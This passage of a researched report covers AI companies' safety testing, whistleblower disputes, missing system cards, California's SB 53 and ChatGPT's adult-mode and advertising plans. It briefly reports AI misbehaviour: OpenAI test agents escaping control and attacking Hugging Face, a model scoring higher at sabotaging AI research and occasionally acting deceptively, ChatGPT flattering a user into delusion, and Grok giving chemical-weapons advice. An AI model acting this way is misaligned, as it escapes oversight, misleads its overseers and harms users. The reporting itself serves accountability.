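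The best argument for longer testing comes from GPT-4. Testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, one person familiar with the work told the Financial Times, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. This is plausible because nobody has a complete list of what a new model can do. Testers have to guess at its abilities and find a way to bring them out, and the result can depend on how they phrase a request or which tools they give the model, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

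A tester with two months can follow up a partly successful answer, consult a specialist and write new tests, while one with a week will mostly run existing tests, which cover dangers someone has already thought of. The developer also needs time to fix any problems the tests reveal and test the model again.

Some useful tests are inherently slow. To estimate what a determined attacker could do with a model, a developer can fine-tune it (train it further on specialised material such as biology data) and then measure its abilities again. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biology task and none for newer models.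 OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the finished model. The company said the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. If so, the practice does little harm, but outsiders cannot check the company's claim.

Not every model needs two months of testing, however. GPT-4's testers had little experience with models so capable, and later testers could reuse their methods. Automated tests can also repeat in hours what once took people weeks, although they are better at finding familiar problems than new ones. GPT-4's long testing period also did not prevent shortcuts such as Microsoft's test in India.

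### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure the day after it launched GPT-4o. In a friendly parting message, Sutskever said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike also resigned, but he criticized the company, writing on X on 17 May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

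Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI was long overdue in taking the implications of artificial general intelligence seriously. His most concrete complaint was that his team, which he said had been "sailing against the wind" for months, had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture.

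Jan Leike's resignation is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities but weak evidence about the GPT-4o release. He did not name GPT-4o, any test that OpenAI had skipped, or any release that it should have delayed. Many people connected his phrase "shiny products" with GPT-4o because he wrote four days after its launch, and they may be right. But his team worked mainly on controlling future systems, and a shortage of computing power for that research does not show that OpenAI tested a current product badly.

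The complaint about computing power is well supported. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to that. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

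Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage had become worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost its most influential advocate, Sutskever, who never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Another source disagreed, saying the problem had existed from the start. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

OpenAI's promise was so vague that the company could perhaps have argued it had not broken it. One source said the team never learned whether it would receive equal amounts each year or very little until the fourth year. In the terms of the paper Toner co-wrote, the pledge looked like an attempt to tie the company's hands. It worked poorly because outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping it, and the team could not hold the company to a schedule.

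Altman and Greg Brockman replied by thanking Leike and saying that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing over theoretical research into future ones. That position is defensible, but it was less convincing because OpenAI had just squeezed the tests of its newest model into a week. The company dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups.

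### The exit agreements

On the day Leike posted his criticism, the news site Vox reported why so few former employees had made similar criticisms. OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (central passage reproduced in Willison, 2024).

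Equity made up much of an OpenAI employee's pay, and a company normally cannot take equity back once it has vested. A second Vox article, based on leaked documents, reports that OpenAI sent departing staff a letter saying they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity".

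OpenAI also applied pressure through its control over share sales. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI told him he would not be eligible for future tender offers. He would still own shares that might be worth millions of dollars, but he might never be able to sell them.

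According to The Decoder, the terms became public largely because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, refused to sign and told Vox about them. Others had signed, including Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, who wrote that he had done so about a year earlier solely to keep his equity.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then found his signature on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or keep them from selling it. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, had signed one of the separation letters.

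Altman's signature shows that he could have known about the clauses, though not that he had read them. He was asking former employees to take his word that he hadn't known, six months after a board had dismissed him for a lack of candour. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman of lying directly to employees about what he knew, in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was not a neutral witness, because he worked for Anthropic by then.

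OpenAI withdrew most of the terms within a week of Vox's first report. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and released former employees from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

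Kwon told employees that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month before the article. OpenAI might have removed the provision eventually, but the publicity almost certainly made it act faster and go further. The reports about exit agreements had the clearest effect of all the criticism that spring.

Few former employees criticized OpenAI's releases before May 2024, but because of the non-disparagement agreements, this was poor evidence that they approved of the releases. The agreements even covered people whose later jobs required independence. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee connected with the evaluator METR describes signing the secret clause. This person had assumed that OpenAI could not possibly enforce a strict reading of it, and had sold their shares in the company to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's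 work.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI. Former employees Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, while two other former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

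The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to tell anyone. Confidentiality agreements prevented employees from informing the public. Ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it mostly covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. California's SB 53 later addressed part of this gap.

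They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism in which staff can also speak to the public, provided they protect trade secrets
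- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

OpenAI had already conceded much of the point about non-disparagement. It also had an anonymous hotline, the "Integrity Line", which it said it had introduced in March, before the letter. But the hotline was internal and did not give employees a channel to an independent organisation, and employees who distrust management may not trust its promise of anonymity.

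Public disclosure was the hardest demand for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one existed, and should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily. Until a company created such a process, they wanted employees to be free to go public. They did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and a company could reasonably fear that any employee who lost an internal argument would claim the process had failed. The signatories answered that if the company alone could decide, the protection would be worth little in the cases where people needed it most.

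In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an OpenAI spokeswoman says the company is proud of its safety record, agrees that rigorous debate is crucial and will keep engaging with governments and other groups. OpenAI's public response did not address the demands individually. Platformer reports no response from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

Platformer was sympathetic but found the accusations thin, because the signatories had not connected their general fears to particular products or said much about what safe development would look like. The confidentiality agreements may have been one reason. Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. This was the only claim outsiders could check, and it turned out to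 be substantially correct. Microsoft first denied it but later admitted to the unapproved test in India.

Saunders said in a podcast interview that he had seen a pattern at OpenAI of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February 2024, so he was describing the period before GPT-4o and did not witness its testing. His account still lends support to later reports that this testing was rushed.

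### Questions from Congress and a new committee

ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law, and a letter of 1 July urging the agency to act. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards Congress created for people who report violations. They could point to an SEC rule against obstructing such reports, but no comparable rule required OpenAI to test GPT-4o for longer than a week.

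Members of Congress sent Altman three letters within three weeks, each drawing on the critics in a different way. Five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent the first on 22 July, and it contained twelve questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would honour its 20% pledge, stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements and give up any power to keep critics from selling shares. They also asked whether independent experts could test its models before release. The senators named no critics and referred only to "recent reports", but their footnotes cite the articles about Leike's resignation, the open letter, the exit agreements and GPT-4o's tests.

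Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, cited the "Right to Warn" letter, the SEC complaint and the Post's report on GPT-4o, but his three questions were about employment agreements, reports to federal authorities and SEC investigations (Grassley, 2024). He also misread the Post, writing that several employees had admitted that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. Both words came from the preparedness team's representative, who had said he did not think the team had skirted the tests.

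On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked the most detailed questions about releases. Warren and Trahan (2024) quoted Leike and Saunders without naming them in the text. They also quoted the SEC whistleblowers and Toner's account of why the board had dismissed Altman. They asked for a list of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, and a flowchart showing who could veto a release. They also asked whether OpenAI had changed its review process since the test in India and the rushed evaluation of GPT-4o.

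OpenAI had answered the Schatz group on 31 July. Kwon promised that the company would keep allocating 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV. The computing commitment was worded more broadly than the pledge OpenAI had made when it announced Superalignment, since "safety-related research" could include work by many other teams. Altman added that OpenAI was negotiating an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model.

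Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for its employment agreements twice in July, but the company had not supplied them by the time he published his letter. None of the three letters was a subpoena, so OpenAI could largely choose what to disclose.

Kwon also pointed the senators to the board's new Safety and Security Committee, which was reviewing the company's processes. The senators had already mentioned the committee in their letter, so it cannot have been a response to them. OpenAI created it in late May, less than two weeks after Leike resigned, and the timing suggests that the criticism had some influence. But in Bloomberg's account of his reply, Kwon did not credit any critic for the committee's creation.

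The committee was set up to make recommendations to the board and later gained the power to delay a release. Its work remained hard for outsiders to see. In September 2026, after the incidents involving escaped OpenAI agents, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked Altman when the committee had learned of them and whether OpenAI had ever rejected its recommendations.

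## Late and missing safety reports, 2025–2026

In the spring of 2025 the dispute over how long developers tested their models widened to include whether they published the results. Outsiders can check publication much more easily than testing time, because they can see whether a system card is on the company's website on release day. In July 2023 seven leading developers, including Google and OpenAI, had told the White House that they would publish safety evaluations of significant new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group that included xAI promised to assess the risks of frontier models and to be open about how they did it, but nobody could fine a company for breaking either promise.

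### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and many people considered it the most capable on the market, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Google had still not published a report by mid-April, which a Fortune article cited by Obsolete called a violation of the White House and Seoul commitments. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one at the end of the month.

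Neither commitment set a deadline in days, so Google could argue that it was late without having broken either one. That defence is weak because the people who rely on a safety report are mostly deciding whether and how to use a model, and for three weeks they had to decide without one. The word "experimental" also describes how finished a product is, which has little to do with how much harm it could do once it is public.

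On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked the company to say when it considers a model deployed, commit to publication dates for future reports, and name its outside testers. Google said it was honouring its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models go through rigorous safety checks, some by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google was defending its testing of the model, but the main complaint was about how long the public had waited for the results.

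### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and published no system card. It advertised the model as a significant improvement on GPT-4o in coding and following instructions. When reporters asked about the missing card, the company said GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would therefore not get one.

This argument has some merit. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, and repeating the full set of tests for every minor release would leave less time for the important ones. But OpenAI was deciding for itself what counted as frontier, and its practice was inconsistent. Obsolete points out that OpenAI released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing its safety report, even though that report called the product a frontier model.

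The day after the GPT-4.1 launch, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, broadly welcomed the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, and in 2025 developers could withdraw such promises without explaining why.

### Grok 4 and criticism from rivals

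xAI, Elon Musk's company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, again without a system card. A day earlier, the Grok chatbot on Musk's social network X had called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic abuse. Two researchers at rival companies then criticized xAI in public, as described by Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

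Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said xAI was "reckless" to launch Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests. He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI also had problems, but said they at least did something to assess their models before release and documented the results. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He said Grok would give advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought amplified the worst problems of emotional dependence on chatbots.

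Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the 9 July launch, with results on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on the model's honesty, and on how often it refused harmful requests. The card makes Hendrycks's statement more believable, but it cannot establish what xAI had tested before the launch.

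Barak said he had been reluctant to post because he worked for a competitor, OpenAI. Three months earlier, OpenAI had also released a model, GPT-4.1, without a system card.

A critic's employment at a rival company matters more for some claims than for others. Anyone could confirm that xAI had published no card, and anyone with an account could ask Grok about chemical weapons. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong ran such tests and found "no meaningful safety guardrails". On these points a rival's researcher is a credible critic. But Marks was guessing when he said that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release. Hendrycks was better placed to know, although he had his own reasons to defend the company.

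The bigger problem with relying on rivals is selection bias. Researchers risk less by criticizing a competitor than their own employer, so the public will hear more about failings at companies watched by many competitors' staff than about equally serious failings that only insiders can see. Barak and Marks reduced this worry a little. Barak credited Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek for publishing cards, and Marks conceded faults at companies other than xAI. But neither applied the same test to his own employer in these posts.

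### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a different AI safety bill, SB 1047, the year before (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). OpenAI and Google had both lobbied against SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

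The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

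The whistleblower provisions meet some of the demands in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. A developer may not forbid or punish a report by an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The protection is narrower than the signatories wanted, because it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it gives nobody a right to go to the press.

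According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state lets companies design their own precautions because AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical rules and the companies hold most of the expertise. In return, public bodies get ways to check what the companies claim. The weakness is that SB 53 sets no minimum for the precautions. A company that promised only a week of testing, as long as OpenAI gave GPT-4o, could comply by testing for a week.

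SB 53 would still have changed the three disputes of 2025. Google would have had trouble defending its 22-day delay, because the law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation but not public products labeled experimental. xAI's six-week delay would have been even harder to defend. For GPT-4.1, the amount of computing power used in training, which OpenAI has not published, would have mattered more than OpenAI's opinion about what is frontier. Adler would have been entitled to an explanation for the missing commitment on fine-tuning.

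Other governments have adopted similar duties. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to SB 53, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models around the time they put it on the market, but they need not publish most of it. Under the code, they should also not retaliate against workers who take safety concerns to the authorities, and should remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom in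 August 2025 that it intended to sign the code, described the requirements as similar to many that California was considering, and asked him to avoid duplication.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. This time it published a system card, which became the main evidence against the company.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier launch. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High threshold, but the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, and it solved 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

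Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. It argued that the law required OpenAI to follow its own framework, that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not seem to have them in place. Such safeguards are meant to prevent a model from causing harm of its own accord, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research.

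OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the document. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for long periods without human direction (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in substitute tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI had already conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version.

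Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, denied that there was any ambiguity. He thought OpenAI was using ambiguity as an excuse not to admit that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Calvin was not neutral, since Encode had sponsored SB 53 and OpenAI's lawyers had subpoenaed both Encode and the Midas Project in 2025. But the disputed passage is public, so readers can check his interpretation against it.

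The OpenAI framework has a table that lists the risk associated with each capability threshold in one column and the safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column lists protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by OpenAI's own staff, and does not mention autonomy. The words OpenAI relied on, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", are in the risk column, where they introduce a scenario in which a model evades the controls that confine it and OpenAI can no longer keep track of the model's other risks.

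OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy. If the danger arises only when a model has both abilities, there is little point in guarding against it when one is missing. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy also gives this reading some support. It calls for a misalignment report when a model is High in any category, and one could read this as applying only to models that also have long-range autonomy.

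Even so, the framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. In the safeguards column, which sets out what OpenAI must do, the requirement's only condition is large-scale internal use. The framework also lists, among the claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report, that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI could therefore have written the report and argued in it that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the necessary autonomy. Instead, OpenAI read the framework as not requiring a report for a model that lacked this autonomy.

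*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary written before the dispute, also said that High cybersecurity capability triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but added "probably". Its author had no stake in this release, so the hedge suggests the framework's wording was a little less clear than Calvin thought.

A misalignment report would have been difficult to write. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. Some of the evidence it did have was concerning. The card describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and a US government testing body found the model still making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research found it better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments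 based mainly on what a model is unable to do. However, the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning multi-stage attacks, and Apollo rarely caught it acting deceptively.

OpenAI also monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and wrote that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that a safeguards report on internal deployment would require. That statement is more damaging than the argument over columns because, if the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI came close to stating in its own document that it had not met the requirement.

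A court would not necessarily fine the company. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation on the day of the release, which would help it against a charge of misleading the public, but not necessarily against a charge of failing to follow its framework. The framework's standard is also vague. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, wording that the same commentary criticized as almost meaningless. A judge would have to decide what was sufficient with little guidance from the text.

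In April 2025 OpenAI could answer the GPT-4.1 complaint with one sentence to a reporter. Ten months later it had to defend its reading of a table and faced possible fines if it was wrong. Outsiders now have much more leverage, but companies also have a reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary. OpenAI could have amended its plan before the launch and explained why.

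### The attorney general's response

In February the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office has not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. Keeping the two frameworks separate could make it easier for the company to argue that some of its promises are still voluntary. The new framework also added commitments that OpenAI could fail to keep, including one to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, one of which is loss of control.

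The Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of at least three violations of SB 53 that year. OpenAI had said it would assign tiers, but the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave none in any category, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. This accusation is simpler than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it does not depend on what a sentence means. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied and pointed to its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which do not include loss of control as a category.

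By then Bonta had a more urgent reason to investigate OpenAI: its test models had escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face. He announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He told a conference that month that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

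Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He asked for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change how the company works, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither claim was brought directly under SB 53, which has a much larger maximum fine. But the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business practices and those that are unlawful under other statutes, so the state can use it to sue over a developer's broken safety promises even where SB 53 does not apply.

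OpenAI's promises about testing are central to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. He says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give his office details. He also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control.

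OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri objected that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

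OpenAI had itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would oblige its competitors to take precautions that OpenAI had to adopt anyway after July, but it would also give the state a more specific requirement to enforce than a company's own framework. Two days after Bonta filed his lawsuit, California went further and published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

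## Adult content and advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's critics have also objected to decisions about ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where nobody feared losing control of the AI. In October 2025 the company announced that it would let adults use ChatGPT for erotica, and in February 2026 it began testing advertisements. A former employee criticized each decision in the New York Times. OpenAI shelved the erotica but kept the advertisements.

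### The plan for erotica

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. He said that OpenAI had reduced the mental health problems among ChatGPT's users and could now relax some restrictions. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes him as saying the company would "treat adult users like adults". Users would also be able to make the chatbot friendlier or more "human-like", according to The American Bazaar.

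Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, replied later that month in an essay syndicated in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He had seen firsthand why OpenAI had banned erotica. In the spring of 2021, his team found that a prominent customer's role-playing game, which ran on OpenAI's technology, was producing sexual stories, some about children or violent abductions. Both players and the AI started such stories. One analysis classified more than 30% of players' conversations as lewd.

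OpenAI prohibited erotic uses after months of argument about users' freedom. Adler writes that staff worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, rather than objecting to erotica as such. This attachment could be dangerous for people with mental health problems, and staff had no tools for managing it safely.

Adler could therefore explain what problem OpenAI had to solve before it lifted the ban, but he didn't know from experience whether it had done so. He had left by January 2025, when *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported his departure. Without relying on inside knowledge, he argued that Altman had offered little evidence and that the company's record was a reason not to take its word. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced some users' delusions. It later admitted that it had not tested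 for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Adler estimated that such a test would cost less than $10 in computing power.

Outsiders can measure sycophancy themselves if a user gives them the conversations. Adler did this with the conversations of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded over several weeks that he had made a great mathematical discovery. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). One man's conversations, studied because they had gone badly, cannot show how common the problem is, but OpenAI has the data to measure that.

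Adler asked the company to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of harm. According to Futurism, OpenAI had that week estimated how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or of planning suicide. It gave no earlier figures, so readers could not check Altman's claim that the problem had shrunk. Regular figures could also mislead, since better detection may find more cases even as the true number falls. Still, the request was modest, because OpenAI presumably had earlier data to compare if it knew that the risk had fallen.

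### Objections inside OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's current employees, advisers and investors also objected to ChatGPT's erotic mode, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026), and one adviser warned that the company might create a "sexy suicide coach".

They also worried about children. Adult mode depended on OpenAI's ability to tell adults from minors, and the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) warned that failed age checks could expose millions of minors to explicit material. With around 800 million weekly users, even a low error rate would let many children through, but a stricter check would turn away more adults. SMARTmania's *ChatGPT for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé* reports that some adults already complain that ChatGPT has put them in its teenage mode, and that they may have to supply a selfie or an identity document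 to get out of it.

OpenAI dismissed one critic, Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had earlier criticized adult mode, and that the company told her she was dismissed for sex discrimination against a male colleague. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she told the newspaper, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. TechSpot summarizes the other account, that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

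The public facts fit both accounts. The order of events proves little, because an executive in charge of product policy would probably have views on a product like this. Outsiders have not seen the colleague's complaint or the evidence for it. Even if OpenAI's explanation is true, employees who shared Beiermeister's doubts could not easily check it, and some may have become more careful about what they said.

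OpenAI delayed adult mode twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said it was concentrating on other products, TechSpot reports. It also said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). This is fairly close to what Adler wanted, except that he had asked to see the evidence. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

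### Zoë Hitzig's case against advertising

Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI, where she worked on early safety policies and helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, in the week ChatGPT's first advertising tests began, and explained why in a New York Times essay, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same week.

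In the essay, which DT Next republished, Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive and that advertisements could help pay for free access, and she did not think advertising was immoral. But users had confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to ChatGPT, partly because they thought it had no hidden motive. She warned that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet understands or can prevent.

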